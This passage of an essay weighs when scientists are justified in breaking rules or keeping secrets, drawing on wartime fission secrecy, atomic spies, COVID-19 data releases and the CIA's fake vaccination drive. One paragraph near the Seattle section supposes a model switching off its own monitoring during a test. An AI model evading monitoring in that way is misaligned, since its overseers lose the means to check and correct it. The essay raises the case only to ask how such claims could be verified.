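A laboratory that expects somebody else to publish also has little reason to wait, even if it agrees entirely about the danger, because it would lose the credit for the discovery and prevent nothing. A pact of silence can therefore collapse just because its members predict that it will, and false signs of a leak are as damaging as real ones. The news story was one false sign. Another appeared at Columbia, where George Pegram, the head of physics, had to decide whether to release the delayed papers. Szilard had told the results to Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, under a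 promise of secrecy. According to Szilard, Rabi found that Goldhaber knew them and took this as proof that they were out. Pegram, who did not know how many people had joined the pact, decided to publish.

Szilard's plan dealt with some of these problems. The dated manuscripts protected scientists' credit, and he later suggested paying young physicists for papers they held back. But he lacked authority, so he sought a public mandate, which the government declined to give. In April 1940 he raised secrecy with President Roosevelt's uranium committee, and an admiral who was present suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

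Szilard could at least withhold his own work. That February he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, and asked the journal not to print it yet. He wanted secrecy more than any other physicist did, but he also feared that the government would do nothing, so he used the paper as a threat. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* describes how he drafted a letter for Albert Einstein, warning the White House that the paper would appear unless promised research money arrived. The money soon came.

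In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, which would undergo fission. At Szilard's urging, Turner delayed publication. Less than a month later the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of that process. They had not noticed that their work had anything to do with fission, so they were not disagreeing with anyone about the danger. German physicists read the paper. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that any of them who knew the theory of fission could have inferred from the paper that the new element would work in a bomb.

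Protests against the Berkeley paper came from as far away as Britain and helped Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist who had talked at length with Szilard, organise a better system for withholding research. Breit sat on a committee of the National Research Council, and on his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by post, released the harmless ones and held back the rest, promising to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission. The official American history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary.

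Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was falling to the German army as he wrote his letters, and physicists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier now felt they were almost at war. He also had the name of a respected institution behind him, and he needed only a few editors to agree, rather than every laboratory. Those editors could hold back a paper even if its author had never heard of the danger.

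### The graphite measurement

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, which is a form of carbon. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side.

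For decades, withholding Fermi's figure for neutron absorption in graphite looked like the great success of scientific secrecy. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher value, and the German project pursued heavy water, of which it never had enough. Weart wrote that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) disagree in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime results and simulated Bothe's experiment with modern data. Both sides had used the same wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made all their absorption figures wrong by about a fifth. Bothe's graphite was still poor after this error was corrected. It contained nearly five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity, mostly boron, as the graphite Fermi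 used in the first working reactor in December 1942. American manufacturers had made their graphite from an exceptionally pure petroleum coke found in Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron but thought making purer carbon was practically impossible.

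The secret figure was less valuable than it seemed. Fermi's number was close to the modern value for pure carbon, but his graphite was impure and should have given a higher one, so Park and colleagues think his result came from an experimental error. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, had already predicted the same number from theory. Publication might still have encouraged the Germans to look harder for good graphite. A manager at Siemens, which made Bothe's graphite, said after the war that the company could have supplied a small quantity of a purer grade in 1940. That would not have helped much, since Fermi's reactor used more than 350 tonnes.

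Popp and colleagues go further and conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme, because its physicists never worked out how a bomb would function. So Szilard was wrong about how close the danger was, though he had no way of finding out. Secrecy also hindered physicists in Britain, who did not have Fermi's result and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Even so, withholding the figure was sensible in 1940. It delayed some physicists by a year or two, the Americans could reverse the decision at any time, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe.

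### Hall and Fuchs

Theodore Hall was 18 when the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, recruited him from Harvard to work at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the bomb was designed. In October 1944, on a trip to New York for his nineteenth birthday, he and his former roommate, Saville Sax, contacted Soviet agents. Hall explained himself only in the 1990s. In a statement carried by The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, he wrote that he had worried about what an American monopoly of atomic weapons might lead to if a depression followed the war. The anthropologist Gusterson (2023) adds that Hall had heard that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said the bomb's real target was the Soviet Union.

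Hall described implosion to the Soviets, the use of conventional explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates, and gave them more details of the design in 1945. According to the Nuclear Museum, he also gave them information on the hydrogen bomb after the war. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he never faced charges.

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had become a British citizen, gave the Soviets much of the same information. In his confession, *Klaus Fuchs confesses* (1950), he said he had at first meant only to tell them that the work existed. They asked for details, and he supplied them. He considered disclosing the principle of the plutonium bomb the worst thing he had done. Later he had doubts and began to withhold some material, but he could not take back what he had already handed over. He had set his own limit in private, so nobody could object when he moved it. Time's *East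 Germany Return of the Traitor* quotes his explanation that he kept his communist and democratic loyalties in "two separate compartments".

Neither man knew that the other was leaking. Anyone in Hall's position would naturally weigh the effect of one leak, but Soviet scientists could check the two against each other. Los Alamos had about 2,500 staff at its peak, and many of them knew something worth passing on. The secret got out even though nearly all of them kept it.

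People with authority had also considered whether to tell the Soviets. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) recounts that Bohr personally urged Roosevelt and Churchill to share nuclear technology with all nations to avoid an arms race. They rejected the idea in September 1944, a month before Hall went to New York. Hall presumably did not know this, but he secretly gave one foreign government what two accountable leaders had just decided to withhold, and what Bohr had wanted to share openly and under international control.

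### Judging the leak by the peace that followed

Hall's defenders say the leak made the world safer. The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* cites declassified American plans from the late 1940s for a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. It argues that the Soviet bomb, first tested in August 1949, made such an attack impossible. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and the article gives Hall part of the credit. It concedes that he was wrong to expect a nuclear standoff to lead to a ban, since an arms race followed.

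The argument credits the leak with too much. Soviet physicists would have built a bomb without Hall or Fuchs, only later. Gusterson puts the difference at about two years, and Hall's biographers, Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, at two to five. The leak can therefore be credited only with what it prevented in the few years when the Soviet Union would otherwise have had no bomb, not with the decades of peace between two nuclear powers that followed. An American attack was possible during those years, but armed forces draw up many plans that no president approves. The leak may also have done harm in the same period, because Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and might have been more hesitant without a bomb.

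The absence of nuclear war is also weak evidence about how risky the leak was, because the Cold War happened only once and can't be rerun to see how often it ends in war. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the leak left a 10% chance of nuclear war or a 40% chance. After several decades without a war, they should favour the lower figure by only three to two, since the chance of peace was 90% on one view and 60% on the other.

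A better test is whether Hall's decision was reasonable given what he could have known. At 19 he had secondhand reports of American intentions and little idea of what Stalin's government would do with a bomb. He could not limit how it used the design or take the design back. Gusterson, who thinks Hall may have had a naive faith in the Soviet state, once asked a Soviet weapons designer how it had felt to give Stalin the bomb. The man said he could finally sleep, because his country was safe from the Americans. Gusterson still doesn't think the world of mutual deterrence that Hall helped create is worth celebrating.

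### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, heard Groves himself make a remark like the one that alarmed Hall. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, who had joined the project to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

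Rotblat's reason for being at Los Alamos had weakened much earlier. He told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that soon after arriving he saw the scale of the American effort and realised that Germany could not match it in time. He stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut. Other scientists who had joined for the same reason could also have left, but very few seem to have considered it. Rotblat found that the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped that it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers.

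The project may have partly pushed Rotblat out, according to his biographer, Andrew Brown, whose view the historian Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Groves was worried about foreign scientists taking secrets home, Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality, and the head of the British team had reason to simplify matters by sending non-British members away. Brown does not doubt Rotblat's convictions, and both accounts of his departure could be true.

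Rotblat withdrew only his own labour when he resigned, and his departure did not slow work on the bomb. Nor did he warn anyone. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviets, and although they conceded that it was worthless, they insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore did not hear his objections at the time, and the public did not learn the story until 1985. By then he had spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons and had helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to control the weapons.

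### The Franck Report and the petition

By 1945 Szilard was at the project's laboratory in Chicago, and he no longer feared a German bomb. He wanted to stop the United States from using its own without warning. He arranged to see Roosevelt, who died before the meeting. In May he met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but did not persuade him.

In June, Szilard and six Chicago colleagues, in a committee chaired by James Franck, signed a report to the government. They described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make an international agreement on nuclear weapons much harder. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first.

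The Franck Report came too late, though the scientists who signed it apparently did not know that. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the president on atomic policy, had unanimously recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report on 12 June with a letter disagreeing with it. It then went to a panel of four scientists: Compton himself, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On 16 June the panel replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

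Szilard tried once more on 17 July, the day after the first successful test, when he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had rejected surrender terms made public in detail. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves through Groves's deputy, but Truman never saw it. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves kept it until August, then sent it to the secretary of war's office, where an assistant marked it "Secret" and filed it.

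The scientists had a good case on the arms race, which did follow, although nobody can know whether a demonstration would have prevented it. They left the decision to the people with the authority to make it, so officials could ignore them if they were mistaken, but also if they were right. The report and the petition were secret, so no newspaper or member of Congress could take up the argument, and both had to pass through people who opposed them. Most of the scientists at Los Alamos did not know that either existed. One of them, Rudolf Peierls, later wrote that he and his colleagues had trusted their leaders to decide responsibly, and had overestimated those leaders' vision.

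## Scientists who broke orders at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic

The Chicago physicists sent their objections through official channels, and their petition ended up in a file. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, also first told officials what he knew. Six days later, on 11 January 2020, he let a colleague publish it despite a government order. The following month, researchers in Seattle tested stored swabs for the new coronavirus and reported a result without the approvals that regulators said they needed. Both acts did good within days, so they are useful cases for identifying conditions that can justify acting without permission.

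### The order not to publish

On 3 January Zhang's laboratory at the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center received a sample from a 41-year-old market trader hospitalised in Wuhan with an unexplained pneumonia. By 2 a.m. on 5 January Zhang's team had worked out the virus's genome, the full sequence of its genetic code. It was a coronavirus closely related to the one that caused SARS, which killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. A laboratory with a virus's genome can design a test for it and start designing a vaccine without a sample.

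China's National Health Commission had issued an order on the day the box arrived. According to the machine translation in U.S. Right to Know's *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows*, nobody could release information about the virus without authorisation, and laboratories that already had samples had to hand them to designated institutions or destroy them on the spot. Commission officials later said the order was meant to prevent an accidental release of an unknown pathogen and to get consistent results from four state laboratories, according to CBS News' *Inside the WHO's early struggle to get coronavirus data from China*.

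The second reason, the need for verification, had some basis. Shi Zhengli of the Wuhan Institute of Virology had a nearly complete genome by 2 January. Quammen writes in *How Virologists in China Worked to Warn the World About COVID-19* that she held it back because the first published SARS genome had contained mistakes. Her laboratory and two others sequenced the new virus separately and compared their results. But she had a confirmed genome by 6 January and still did not release it, so verification explains only the first few days of the delay.

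Zhang tried several ways to share his findings without openly defying the government. On 5 January he reported his result to the health authorities and recommended precautions. The same day he uploaded the genome to GenBank, a public American database that can take days or weeks to process a submission. He and Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney, reasoned that a ban on publishing did not forbid them to submit a paper, and they had submitted one to *Nature* by 7 January. Zhang later said he had not known about the Commission's order. According to other accounts, he was well aware that the government wanted silence.

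### Fifty-two minutes

On 10 January Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, tweeted that something was very wrong if scientists were preparing papers on the outbreak while the World Health Organization (WHO) went without the information. Holmes recognised himself in the tweet and rang Farrar. According to Farrar's account in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *If anything happens to me, this is what you need to know* (2023), the two men decided to tell their Chinese contacts that they would release the sequence themselves unless it came out within 24 hours, although neither of them had it.

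Zuckerman writes in *Sounding the First Alarm on Covid-19* that Holmes had been pressing Zhang for days and Zhang had resisted. On the morning of 11 January, Holmes phoned Zhang, who was on a plane about to leave Shanghai. Zhang recalls in TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out* that he asked for one minute to think before he agreed. A colleague emailed the file to Holmes, and 52 minutes later it was on virological.org, an open website where virologists share data. Holmes had not looked at the file first, and he told Zuckerman that it "could have been DNA from a blowfly."

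Chinese companies announced test kits within a week. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalized their vaccine design on 13 January. In Thailand, scientists had already found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no sequence to compare it with until the post appeared.

How much credit Zhang and Holmes deserve for this depends on when the official sequences would otherwise have come out. CBS News reports that government laboratories raced to publish theirs on 12 January only because of the post. Quammen, however, writes that the head of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention and his team had submitted sequences to GISAID, another database, late on 9 January, and *Trends and impacts of SARS-CoV-2 genome sharing* dates China's first release on GISAID to 10 January. If the official sequences were already on their way, the post may have saved only a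 day or two. Even that would have helped, since retrospective Chinese figures imply that the outbreak doubled about every four days that month. But the genome could not slow the virus by itself. China did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January, and one study cited by TIME estimated that locking down a week earlier would have cut Chinese cases by 66%.

At least four laboratories had the genome by 5 January, and any one of them could have published it. The unilateralist's curse would normally be a reason to hesitate. But the government had threatened to punish anyone who published, so the other laboratories' silence was weak evidence that publication would do harm. People who try to judge a risk from their colleagues' inaction should also consider whether those colleagues would have been punished for acting.

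### What it cost Zhang

Shanghai's health authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification" on 12 January. They gave no reason, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close*, and the centre's four requests to reopen went unanswered. The evidence is mixed on whether they closed it as punishment for the genome's release. An Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News' *Toxic* dates the closure to 6 January, five days before the release and one day after Zhang had urged officials to act. Zhang said in 2020 that the authorities had only wanted him to update his safety procedures and that the closure had not lasted long. A colleague said the team screened more than 30,000 samples between late January and April. In a later email, however, Zhang wrote that officials had used their power against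 him and his colleagues.

Citing a person familiar with the situation, McCarthy and Xiong report in *This Chinese virologist shared crucial Covid-19 data. Then his research hit hurdles* that China's CDC forced Zhang out in September 2020. In 2024 the centre that housed his laboratory closed it. He slept outside in protest, and the centre soon let him back in. The centre said it was renovating for safety reasons, while Think Global Health points to the expiry of his agreement with the centre. Holmes traces all of Zhang's troubles to the release of the data. Zhang wrote that year that he and his team had no regrets.

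Holmes worried about getting Zhang into trouble and later asked Chinese officials not to punish him. But Holmes was safe in Sydney, and he had pressed a reluctant colleague to take a risk that he did not share. Zhang's consent matters a great deal, though he gave it in about a minute, while the cabin crew were telling him to switch off his phone.

The closing of Zhang's laboratory may also have made the next disclosure harder. On 16 January the *Lancet* asked Thijs Kuiken, a Dutch veterinary pathologist, to review a paper in confidence. It described a family from Shenzhen who had visited Wuhan, and a relative who had not been there but caught the virus from them. Kuiken urged the journal and the authors to make the finding public at once, but neither did. He understood that the authors were afraid, and Farrar thought the closure had helped to frighten people. Kuiken told the *Lancet* that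 he would inform the WHO if the finding was not public by the morning of 19 January. Farrar had already alerted a WHO official without naming Kuiken, and Kuiken supplied a two-page summary rather than the paper. He broke a rule that reviewers take very seriously, but he told only people who could use the information, and only as much as they needed.

Zhang's example did not free other Chinese scientists to share their data either. In February, the journal editors Wu and Poo (2020) complained in *Moral imperative for immediate release of 2019-nCoV sequence data* that the release of sequences seemed to have slowed. By April the government had imposed new controls on papers about the virus's origins.

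### The swabs in Seattle

The Seattle Flu Study began tracking respiratory viruses across the city in November 2018. Volunteers with symptoms gave nasal swabs and agreed to have them tested for influenza and other respiratory pathogens. In January 2020 a man who lived north of Seattle and had just returned from Wuhan became the first confirmed US case, and over the next month officials found more than a dozen others, all apparently linked to travel in China. Helen Chu, an infectious disease doctor who helped lead the study, and her colleagues wondered whether the virus was also spreading unnoticed among people who had not travelled. They already had swabs that could answer the question. By late February Lea Starita, who ran the laboratory, had a test for the virus, according to Brotman Baty Institute's *How a Group of Seattle Scientists Revealed Covid-19′s Stateside Spread*.

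Two sets of rules restricted what the scientists could do with a positive result. The volunteers had agreed to take part in research, but it was unclear whether that agreement allowed the team to give a named person's result to the authorities. American law also requires a laboratory to hold a certificate before it reports results for use in a patient's care, and the study's research laboratory had none. Its coronavirus test was cleared for research but not for diagnosis, according to GeekWire. The scientists therefore did not have permission to tell volunteers that they had tested positive.

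On 27 February a swab taken three days earlier from a local teenager tested positive. The teenager's infection was one of the first known US cases of community transmission, in which somebody catches a disease locally from an unknown source. The team told the public health authorities before an ethics board agreed, in March, that the study could report such results.

By 29 February the scientists had also sequenced the teenager's virus. It closely resembled the virus from the January patient, whose infection, they suggested, might have started a chain of cases that had gone undetected for six weeks. *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America* describes this finding as decisive in Washington State's early adoption of strict social distancing. By 9 March the study had found the virus in 25 of 2,353 people who had sent in swabs from home. Only seven of the 25 had sought medical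 care, so clinics that tested only their own patients would have missed the other 18.

State regulators then ordered the laboratory to stop testing until it had the right certificate. Two weeks later, on 23 March, the study's leaders and public health officials announced a joint testing programme, which gave the team a public mandate for the testing it had started without permission.

### The regulators' case

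A false positive can keep a family at home or close a school, and a false negative can send an infected person back to work in a nursing home. Certification is meant to catch unreliable tests and mislabelled samples before they cause such harm. Even competent people make these mistakes. The test kits that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out in early February had a faulty component, which was one reason the country was testing so few people.

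Consent rules protect future research as well as the people who have already given samples. The Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to university researchers for research on diabetes. When they learned that scientists had also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry, they banned the university's researchers from their land. A flu study needs thousands of strangers to post swabs to a laboratory, and fewer will do so if they suspect that scientists will decide later what to test for and whom to tell. *Research ethics in a pandemic* raises this problem for the many other collections of samples that officials might want to use in an emergency.

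Repeated breaches would also make each warning less useful. If fifty research laboratories each tested 200 swabs from uninfected people, with an average of one false positive per thousand tests, they would report about ten cases, all of them false. The laboratory with the worst test would probably be the first to announce an outbreak. Health officials could take the Seattle result seriously partly because most other laboratories were following the rules.

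In a commentary quoted by Medical Xpress (2022), Chu and her colleagues called a regulatory framework vital for ensuring that testing is ethical and does no harm. But they complained that state and federal requirements conflicted and left no quick route to approval in an emergency. That is a reason to change the rules, and perhaps to forgive people who broke them in February 2020, but not to let each laboratory decide when the rules apply.

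### Why these acts were easier to defend than most

The strongest point in favour of both acts is that other people could soon find out whether the scientists were right. Holmes posted the genome file unread, but any laboratory with a sample could check it, and the official sequences confirmed it the next day. If he had posted the wrong sequence, some virologists would have wasted a morning. Posting it unread would have been reckless if a mistake could have gone unnoticed for months.

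In Seattle, another laboratory could quickly re-test the teenager's swab, but checking the claim about six weeks of hidden spread took much longer because it required hundreds of genomes from other patients. The claim turned out to be partly wrong. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger et al., 2020) traced most of the local cases to a single introduction in late January or early February, and later simulations in *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2* suggested that the first patient had not started the outbreak. The virus had been spreading undetected, so the policy was still sound, but the team had much stronger evidence for local spread than for when it had begun.

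A claim that others can check quickly may still be dangerous to publish. The genome of a deadly virus that no longer circulates would be just as easy to verify, but publishing it might help someone recreate the virus. Zhang's disclosure was fairly safe because the virus was already infecting people, so the genome was far more useful for stopping it than for spreading it.

Both acts also left other people free to decide how to respond. Virologists could ignore the file, and health officials could repeat the test before acting on it. Both acts had drawbacks for other people, since the closure of the Shanghai laboratory delayed outside researchers who used it, and the teenager had not clearly agreed to let officials see the result. But the scientists did not hide what they had done. Holmes put his name and Zhang's on the post, and Chu's team had told the authorities about its testing, which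 allowed regulators to stop it.

Anyone who followed the case counts could also see the harm of waiting, at least in January. By late February the Seattle team suspected that people were catching the virus locally but could not show this without running the tests.

An AI researcher's public warning is just as open to dispute, but whether anyone can check it depends on the claim. If an employee reports that a model switched off its own monitoring during a particular test, an outside evaluator with access to the model and the records could investigate within days, although the company controls that access. But when Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, nobody could have settled the matter in a week. AI researchers also have no equivalent of a daily case count to show how much harm another month's delay would do. A warning is easier to trust if its author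 separates observations that others can test from forecasts.

An engineer who secretly ruins a training run, by contrast, destroys the best means of finding out whether the model would have been dangerous.

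## The fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan and the ethics of secrecy

The scientists in Shanghai and Seattle broke rules, but they did not hide what they had done. In March 2011 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began a vaccination drive in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and hid its purpose from the parents, the health workers and Pakistan's health authorities. The vaccine was genuine, as far as anyone knows, but the CIA wanted DNA from the children in one house because it suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living there. The plan could work only if it stayed secret, so it is a good case for asking whether secrecy can justify an act that would be wrong if done openly.

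### The drive in Abbottabad

The CIA had suspected the house since the summer of 2010, and had watched it by satellite and from a building nearby. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) explains that the agency wanted definite proof before a raid, because a raid would mean invading the territory of an important partner. Bin Laden's sister had died in Boston in 2010, and a match between her DNA and that of the children in the house would have shown that his family lived there.

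The CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers without telling them about the spying. According to a Guardian report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *CIA Faked Vaccination Drive To Get Bin Laden's Family DNA*, they first gave hepatitis B vaccine in a poor part of the city, which made the project look more authentic. A few weeks later they moved to the rich suburb where the house stood.

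Accounts differ on whether Afridi or a nurse got inside. According to an American official cited in *CIA Ran Fake Vaccine Program to Target Osama Bin Laden* (Schone, 2011), Afridi did, but he never saw bin Laden and didn't get the family's DNA. US special forces raided the house in May and killed bin Laden. On 11 July the Guardian revealed the ruse, and in January 2012 the US defense secretary confirmed that Afridi had worked with the CIA. A Pakistani court later sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison.

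The plan had serious arguments in its favor. A DNA test might have prevented a raid on the wrong family, which could have killed innocent people and caused a crisis between two nuclear powers. Some children also got a free vaccine. The CIA's officers worked for an elected government, so they were not acting purely on their own account, but nobody in Pakistan had authorized them to use its health workers as cover.

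### Vaccination after the exposure

Islamist groups in Pakistan had campaigned against vaccines long before 2011. One Taliban leader, Maulana Fazlullah, had said on the radio that the polio programme was a conspiracy to make Muslims impotent. The news from Abbottabad confirmed only the rumour that vaccinators might be spies, but it probably made the other rumours more believable. In June 2012 a Taliban religious edict warned that polio workers could be spies and gave Afridi as the example.

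Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect on parents. They compared children born before and after the news broke, across districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. Where those parties were popular, parents were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's claims about vaccines.

In a made-up example, vaccination falls from 50% to 48% in a district with few Islamist voters, and from 45% to 35% in one with many. The falls are 2 and 10 percentage points, so the estimated effect of living in the second district is a further fall of 8 points. Anything that lowered vaccination equally across the country, such as an economic slump, cancels out. The method assumes that vaccination would have changed by the same amount in both districts if the news had never come out.

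The main sample covered 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, none of them older than two when interviewers visited. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann left out children born just before the news broke, whose parents were then still deciding whether to vaccinate them. A child counted as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw it on a vaccination card, because parents often misremember. They measured support for Islamist parties by each district's votes in the 2008 election.

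Vaccination fell further where Islamist parties had more support. In districts where support was one standard deviation higher, the share of children with a first polio dose fell by a further 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42%. The additional drop was 5.4 points both for measles and for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Vaccination fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to those at the 10th.

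Vaccination rates fell about 3 percentage points more for girls than for boys for polio and the combined vaccine, which fits the rumour that vaccines would sterilise Muslim girls in particular. Parents in the more Islamist districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a doctor and more likely to use traditional birth attendants.

Among children born before the news, who serve as a check, vaccination rates showed no sign of diverging between more and less Islamist districts. The number of vaccination drives also changed similarly in both groups of districts, which suggests that parents were refusing vaccines rather than not being offered them.

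But the study cannot separate the effect of the ruse itself from that of Taliban propaganda. The Taliban stepped up its propaganda as soon as the news came out, and vaccination fell most where people distrusted mainstream newspapers and television, or did not follow them. Those media covered the ruse well and generally supported vaccines, so the propaganda probably caused much of the fall. The Taliban would have attacked vaccines without the ruse, but it could not have cited a true story about a doctor who worked for the CIA.

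The study also measures differences between districts rather than the total decline in vaccination. If the news discouraged some parents in every district, the estimate leaves out that shared effect. The sample also excludes the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where the Taliban banned vaccination drives.

The evidence on disease is weaker. After the fake campaign was exposed, districts where support for Islamist parties was one standard deviation higher had about 0.8 more polio cases per year, nearly double the average. But this estimate rests on only four years of data, and all of 2011 counts as "after" even though the news broke in July.

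Some of the lost trust came back. The effect was smaller among children born after mid-2012, perhaps because vaccinators had begun working with local religious leaders and carrying books and phone videos in which clerics endorsed the vaccine.

### The killings and the American promise

Attacks on vaccination workers began in Karachi in July 2012 and hit several districts that December, during a national vaccination drive. By early 2015 the attackers had killed seventy health workers. The killers are to blame for those deaths, and some might have attacked vaccinators even without the ruse. But the CIA had given them a pretext, and the victims had nothing to do with the Abbottabad operation.

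Two days after the Guardian reported on the fake vaccination campaign, Andrew Chambers, a former aid worker, warned that it would feed conspiracy theories and could set back the eradication of polio, according to KFF's *Health experts and writers continue to react*. KFF also reported that an alliance of 200 American aid groups later protested to the head of the CIA. Public health experts could have warned the CIA of these consequences beforehand, if it had been able to consult them without revealing the plan.

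In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health wrote to President Obama to protest the fake vaccination campaign. The answer took sixteen months, according to Summers and Morrison's *Fake CIA Vaccine Campaign*. In May 2014 Lisa Monaco, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, replied that the CIA's director had ruled in August 2013 that the agency would make no operational use of vaccination programmes or their workers, and would not seek or exploit genetic material obtained through them. The policy applied worldwide, according to Newswise's *White House Responds to Public Health Deans*.

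The CIA waited nine months to announce a policy that might have reassured parents and vaccinators. In an email from that May, which it released in 2019, the agency said it was publicising the policy "to dispel one canard" that militants had used to justify attacks. A canard is a false story, but this one had been true in Abbottabad. Neither Monaco's letter nor the CIA's statement acknowledged any error, according to iNFOnews' *After polio outbreaks, CIA promises never again to use vaccination programs*.

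The promise was still worth making, because vaccinators could cite it. But a parent in Karachi cannot check whether it is being kept, since any breach would also be secret.

It also applied only to the CIA. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US military secretly used fake online accounts impersonating Filipinos to try to turn people in the Philippines against vaccines and other aid from China, including masks and test kits, as Reuters revealed in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). According to Reuters, the campaign was payback for China's efforts to blame the United States for the pandemic. A senior officer involved told the reporters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," and said that public health had not been a consideration, in remarks that Democracy Now! repeated. The campaign was meant to create distrust of vaccines,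 which in Pakistan had been a side effect of the search for Osama bin Laden, and it did this in a country that the virus had hit especially hard.

### Whether secrecy can make an act right

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that secrecy can sometimes make an act right. He was a utilitarian who believed that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. Most people do best by keeping to simple rules, such as a ban on lying, because they would misjudge the exceptions. But Sidgwick thought that an unusually good judge might do more good by breaking a rule, provided that nobody found out and copied the example. Breaking it openly could be wrong because that would weaken the rule.

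Sidgwick saw that this applied to his own doctrine. If people in general believed that secrecy could justify breaking a rule, many would do it badly. So he concluded, in a published book that Pomona College excerpts, that the opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret". Philosophers call a morality *esoteric* if, by its own standards, some people ought not to believe it. Bernard Williams mocked Sidgwick's version as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors.

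De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They argue that anyone who judges acts by their results has to accept that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. They apply this to a well-known objection to utilitarianism, in which a surgeon performing a delicate brain operation could kill the patient and use the organs to save four other people. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, criticises them for accepting that the killing could be right if it stayed secret. Their view does help explain why people recoil from the idea, since a society in which surgeons openly did this would be terrible.

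The example assumes that the surgeon's act will stay secret. A real surgeon cannot know that no nurse, pathologist or relative will work out what happened, and the CIA's plan became public about four months after the first injections. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also accept that there are strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. In practice, their defence covers acts that will almost certainly stay secret, and a planner who is keen to act is poorly placed to judge which acts those are.

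Brad Hooker, whose theory judges rules by their consequences, rejects Sidgwick's view more directly. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, holds that moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use to justify their actions to others. This is the *publicity condition*, which John Rawls traced to Immanuel Kant. Without it, Hooker points out, a theory could imply that an act was right but that others ought to condemn and punish whoever did it.

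The condition allows some secret acts. A health inspector would learn very little if she told a restaurant when she was coming, so she keeps the time of her visit secret, but everybody can know and accept the rule that inspectors arrive unannounced. A general rule that intelligence services may deceive the people they are hunting might also meet the condition.

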